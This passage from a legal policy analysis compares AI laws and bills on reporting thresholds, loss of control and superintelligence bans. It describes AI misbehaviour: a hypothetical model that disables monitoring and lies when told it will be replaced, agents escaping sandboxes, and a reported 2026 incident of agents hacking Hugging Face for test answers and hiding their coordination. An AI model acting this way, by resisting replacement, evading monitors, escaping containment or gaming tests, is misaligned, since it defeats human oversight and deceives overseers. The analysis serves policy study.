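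New York's academic exemption covers universities but not companies, and only "to the extent" that the university is doing academic research. A New York university that trained a frontier model for a study would not have to produce a framework or incident reports, but it would lose the exemption for any commercial part of the work. The EU exemption depends on whether research is the model's sole purpose, so companies can also qualify and universities do not qualify automatically. Some scholars Pistillo cites argue that a public release ends the EU exemption because the model then has another purpose.

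Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If Alder builds a planning system for a defence ministry, neither Alder nor the ministry has duties under the Act for that system. If the police later use the same system, its use is no longer exclusively military and the Act applies. The exemption refers to systems but not models, so Alder keeps its duties for the underlying model if it also sells that model to civilians.

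In the United States, a laboratory that supplies the Pentagon remains a frontier developer. It can exclude harm from lawful federal activity from its assessment of catastrophic risk, so the assessment may omit the model's most dangerous uses. The proposed FRONTIER Act would also let it delay publishing the report on a confidential deployment if it sent the report to the Under Secretary. New York's law covers only nongovernmental developers, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would have no duties under it.

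### One model from training to release

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged, early enough for all its duties to apply by 2028. Alder has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. It has never trained a frontier model, but its revenue and spending will make it a large frontier developer under all three US texts as soon as it trains one. It plans to sell the new model in Europe and America.

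Alder approves the training run on 21 February 2028 and starts it on 1 March. With 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run passes 10^25 operations on 3 March and 10^26 on 29 March, and ends on 4 April. Alder's engineers use the model from 10 April, and customers get it six months later.

| Date in 2028 | EU AI Act | California and New York | FRONTIER Act bill |
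|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February: Alder approves the run | **First duty:** notify the Commission by 6 March | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 March: training starts | No change | **First duty:** safety framework; in New York, also the company's statement | Nothing, on a narrow reading |
| 3 March: 10^25 operations | Systemic-risk duties begin, on the Commission's account | No change | No change |
| 29 March: 10^26 operations | No change | Incidents clearly reportable | **First duty:** report incidents; emergency orders possible |
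| 10 April: internal use starts | Remaining model duties begin, if internal use counts as placing on the market | Framework governs the risks of internal use | No framework yet |
| 27 June | No change | No change | Framework, auditor and registration due |
| About 10 July | No change | First summary of risk from internal use | First summary of risk from internal use |
| 10 October: release | Remaining model duties begin, if they have not already | Public report on the model | Public report on the model |

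The EU deadline comes first because Alder already knows, when it approves the run, that the model will cross the threshold. If the two weeks started only when the model actually crossed it, the deadline would be 17 March.

California and New York come next because they count compute that Alder intends to use. On the narrow reading of the bill, which counts only compute already used, Alder would have 90 days from 29 March to publish its framework. Its engineers could use the model for eleven weeks before the framework was due, which is a long time for a company that has never handled a model of this size. The delay would not apply to Alder's next model. The July date is approximate because none of the texts specifies when the first three months start.

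If Alder cancelled the release on 9 October and kept the model for its own researchers, no US legal text would require it to publish a report on the model, however long they used it. Officials would still receive the confidential summaries. In Europe, Alder could argue that it had never become the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the Commission would have to show that Alder's internal use of the model was essential to something it sells.

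## Catastrophic risk, loss of control and superintelligence: definitions by harm and capability

The summaries of internal use that Alder would send to California and New York need to cover only "catastrophic risk". The same term limits the safety frameworks and release reports that the US frontier laws require, and the emergency orders that the federal FRONTIER Act bill would allow.

Suppose Alder's researchers find that the model encourages lonely users to stop seeing their friends. The frontier laws require a developer to assess and report only the harms they define, so Alder would have no duty under them to assess or report this one, even though it could be serious. Other laws might deal with it.

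### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in the text from Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

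| | RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced) | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act (laws) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | No number |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, leaving out falls in the value of shares | No number |
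| Must be one incident? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conduct | Weapons; autonomous crimes | Weapons; autonomous crimes and cyberattacks; evading control | As in the state laws, plus cyber weapons | No list |

New York's March 2026 amendments, which Cooley compares with the original 2025 text, widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold and narrowed it by requiring a single incident. An attack that seriously injured 70 people would have been too small under the 2025 text but is large enough now. Thirty attacks that each killed four people could have counted together before but no longer can.

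The U.S. House of Representatives text drops the word "expert-level" from the weapons clause and instead covers assistance from the model that is "not publicly available". Mediocre help would therefore count if nobody could get it elsewhere. Both SB 53 and the bill exclude information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, so Alder can't rely on that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the bill's weapons clause doesn't repeat the limit on sources, so if a free model already gives the same help, Alder could argue in its defense that the help is publicly available.

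All the US definitions measure harm in deaths, injuries and property. Suppose a model escaped Alder's control and gradually gained influence over a government's decisions without killing anyone. Alignment researchers take this kind of outcome very seriously, but it would meet the definition only if it also caused enough injury or property loss in one incident.

The EU AI Act's term, "systemic risk", is broader. It covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Firms that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear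 weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for others, so if Alder signed, it would have to consider the government scenario in Europe. The drawback of the definition is uncertainty, because it sets no numerical threshold for a significant effect on society.

### What a developer must report

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill require every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident". Both define the term by the same four events, but the FRONTIER Act bill drops SB 53's requirement of death or injury from two of them.

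| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | Actual harm needed | Actual harm needed |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 |

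The change matters a great deal for theft. Suppose thieves copy the weights of Alder's model. Under the bill, Alder would have 72 hours to report the theft once it had good reason to believe the theft had happened. In California, Alder would have to report it only once someone was hurt, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months.

The trigger for catastrophic harm may be narrower than it seems. It applies to harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the model helped someone make a poison that killed three people, Alder could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. The trigger clearly excludes a near miss that hurt nobody.

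California normally allows 15 days for a report and New York allows 72 hours, according to Cooley. Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The federal bill would adopt New York's times, and its 24-hour report would go to a law enforcement agency. The 72-hour federal report would only have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary required more by regulation. A developer that failed to report could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay.

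### "Loss of control" has no definition

None of the 22 definitions in the FRONTIER Act bill explains "loss of control", even though the phrase alone can create a duty to report. SB 53's definitions don't explain it either, but its requirement of death or injury makes the gap less important.

On a narrow reading, Alder loses control only if it can't stop the model, while on a wide reading it loses control whenever the model gets outside the limits Alder set, for example by leaving a sandbox (a closed testing environment). If an agent reached the open internet for ten minutes before an engineer shut it down, Alder would have to report this only on the wide reading. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, "evading control". A developer could argue that Congress would have repeated those words if it had meant any escape, however brief.

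The EU code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This would probably cover the ten-minute escape, because Alder had failed to direct the agent reliably, despite still being able to shut it down.

The wide reading would produce many reports of escapes that did no damage. These reports would still be useful, because an escape shows that a safeguard has failed. But officials would need to interpret the totals carefully, since a drop in reports might mean that models had stopped trying to escape or that their escapes had become harder to detect.

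### Deception in a test

Suppose Alder's testers place the model in a simulated company and tell it that they are about to replace it, to see whether it will disable the monitoring software and lie about it. The model does both. Alder owes no incident report under SB 53 or the bill, because the deception trigger excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

The exclusion is sensible because a laboratory that had to report every worrying test result would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. A worrying result should also affect the catastrophic risk assessments that a large developer makes under its framework. But a smaller frontier developer isn't required to have a framework, so it could keep the result to itself.

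The exclusion also depends on what the testers were trying to find. If they were measuring the model's hacking skills and it deceived them about how it got its results, the trigger could apply, because the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception.

### Small harms that add up

Suppose criminals use Alder's model to defraud three million people of $400 each. The total is $1.2 billion, but if two thousand gangs are responsible, each takes only $600,000 on average. People also direct the frauds, so the clause on conduct without meaningful human oversight doesn't apply. If one group of unsupervised agents carried out all the thefts in a week, a court might well treat them as a single incident, but none of the US texts defines where an incident begins or ends.

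The EU definition fits this case better because it concerns risks that spread at scale. But Alder could reply that much weaker models also write convincing scams, so the risk isn't specific to the most capable ones. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents has no minimum number of victims, so one death can be enough to trigger it.

The single-incident rule makes sense because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably have some connection to more than 50 serious injuries in a year, even if the model isn't unusually dangerous. The rule is harder to defend when one flaw causes all the harm. If the model recommended the same wrong dose to a hundred hospitals, the injuries might count as a hundred incidents despite their common cause. The dosing error probably wouldn't meet the conduct test either, since it isn't help with a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape.

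### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the hack took place during internal testing. A duty that began only at release would therefore not have applied.

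Of the three state frontier laws, only California's was in force at the time. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, which rules out the loss-of-control trigger, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. If the agents ran on a frontier model, the remaining trigger, deception, may apply, because their efforts to hide what they were doing look like an attempt to subvert monitoring and the exercise may not have been designed to elicit that.

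Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, because SB 53's list of conduct includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control. OpenAI could have replied that agents searching for test answers were not close to harming 50 people. An event that most people would describe as AI escaping control may therefore have created no duty to report in California.

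The answer would be clearer under the federal bill, because loss of control does not have to cause harm to be reportable. OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours unless it could show that it had kept control throughout.

Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, that the incident exposed deep flaws in the laboratories' cybersecurity and in AI regulation. Members of a Senate subcommittee later wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for adding containment language to the FRONTIER Act and for a committee session in September to amend the bill, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

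The bill could include such language. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects the weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, which mainly concerns intruders. Nothing on the list expressly requires the developer to contain the model itself. A containment clause could add that duty, and it would be a natural place to define loss of control.

### Harm thresholds for stopping a model

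The incident also led lawmakers from both parties to propose a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This capability test is easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act's test of imminent risk, because a model may be capable of great harm but very unlikely to cause it. Lawmakers would also need to reconcile the two bills, because the FRONTIER Act would normally make the Commerce Department the only federal body able to restrict a frontier model over such a danger.

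In October, Politico reported that the AI laboratory Anthropic had given lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays that report, the government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. These figures match California's. Only three kinds of conduct by the model would count: a cyberattack, an escape from its developer's control, or the creation or release of a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as extortion.

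Anthropic's draft would probably also work more slowly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order directly. Under the draft, independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Even if the danger appeared early in a long assessment, the 72 hours would not start until the assessment was complete.

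Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. Part of this criticism seems misplaced, because the threshold determines when the government may stop a model and doesn't give a company permission to injure 50 people. The criticism is stronger against another clause, which would prevent other federal bodies from suspending a model under the framework. If officials expected a model to injure 40 people, the Commerce Department could not use its power to seek a suspension, and no other department could suspend the model under the same law. Tech Times UK cautions that the government might still have other legal options.

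### Defining superintelligence

A harm threshold requires someone to predict an incident. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would avoid this by outlawing AI systems based on their capabilities.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The second definition would cover a bloodless takeover, which the definitions of catastrophic risk leave out.

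The summary dates from 3 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) cover the bill that the sponsors unveiled on 23 September, and both describe only systems that *exceed* human cognition. Roll Call explains that "superintelligence" generally refers to theoretical AI beyond artificial general intelligence, which would itself only equal human reasoning. If the bill also covers systems that match humans, it would ban artificial general intelligence as well.

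Neither version, as described, specifies which humans to compare against. Current language models outperform an average adult on written tests in many subjects, so a prosecutor could argue that they already qualify. A developer would compare them with the best specialist in each field and include tasks that take months.

An earlier U.S. Senate bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), used similar language for a more modest purpose. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to evaluate systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains and potentially modify themselves to circumvent human control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A vague description does less damage when evaluators use it to decide what to look for than when it defines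 a crime. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Precursor traits and today's models

The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such characteristics. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even in a laboratory.

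The sponsors argue that the industry can't be trusted to stop itself. Sanders said it is irresponsible to let AI leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control, and he warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

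Reason objects that the ban would cover the models that frontier laboratories develop today, and cites the sponsors' press release. The release described current models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors. The research entry covers "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Lawyers could argue about what counts as "greatly", but Reason points out that the word doesn't limit "automate".

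Recent figures support much of this objection. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report from Anthropic that, as of August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The table applies five of the traits to current models.

| Precursor trait | Does a current model have it? | What a court would have to decide |
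|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes, for part of the work | Whether automating part of the process is enough |
| Getting round restrictions to hack computers | Yes, judging by the July incident | Little |
| Deceiving humans | Yes; a chatbot can write a convincing lie on request | Whether the ability is enough without a tendency to use it |
| Modifying its own functions | Arguably; an agent can rewrite its own stored instructions | Whether the model's parameters have to change |
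| Giving "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends on the model and the test | How much help counts |

A developer's best defence would be the phrase "the process of artificial intelligence research and development", since no current model runs that whole process alone. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes automating tasks from automating a process, and expects people will still be needed for work that is hard to specify as a task. But this defence applies only to the research trait, and one trait is enough for the ban to apply.

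Reason also objects in principle to banning a system for what it could do rather than for harm it has done. That objection seems less persuasive, because safety law often applies before anyone is hurt, and waiting for the harm makes little sense if the feared harm is human disempowerment. A better objection is that the bill's provisions work poorly together. It would pause advanced AI only until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers could then apply for approval. Casar also said that it would not pause all AI systems. But if nearly every advanced model has a precursor trait, there may be few left to approve. Removing dangerous capabilities under the department's supervision, as the summary describes, might solve this problem. However, nobody has shown how to remove the ability to deceive from a model that can write fiction.

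### Banning recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar called the bill a priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but according to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

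Narayanan also favours this target, and considers fully closed-loop self-improvement arguably more important and tractable to regulate than compute thresholds, superintelligence or harm thresholds. Such self-improvement could remove the points at which people oversee AI development. A ban on the process would also be easier to obey than a ban on the ability, which would stop Alder from keeping any model able to automate research. If the law forbade only the closed loop, Alder could keep such a model and leave people in charge of the research.

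It would be hard to decide when self-improvement is fully autonomous. Suppose Alder's agents choose the experiments, write the training code and build the next model, while an engineer approves each stage after reading a one-page summary that the agents wrote. A ban on "fully autonomous" self-improvement might not apply, although the engineer contributes almost nothing. Under California's privacy rules on automated decisions, a human reviewer doesn't count if they can't interpret the output or change the result. A ban on self-improvement would need a similar test, and inspectors would have to apply it inside the laboratory, before any model reached the public.
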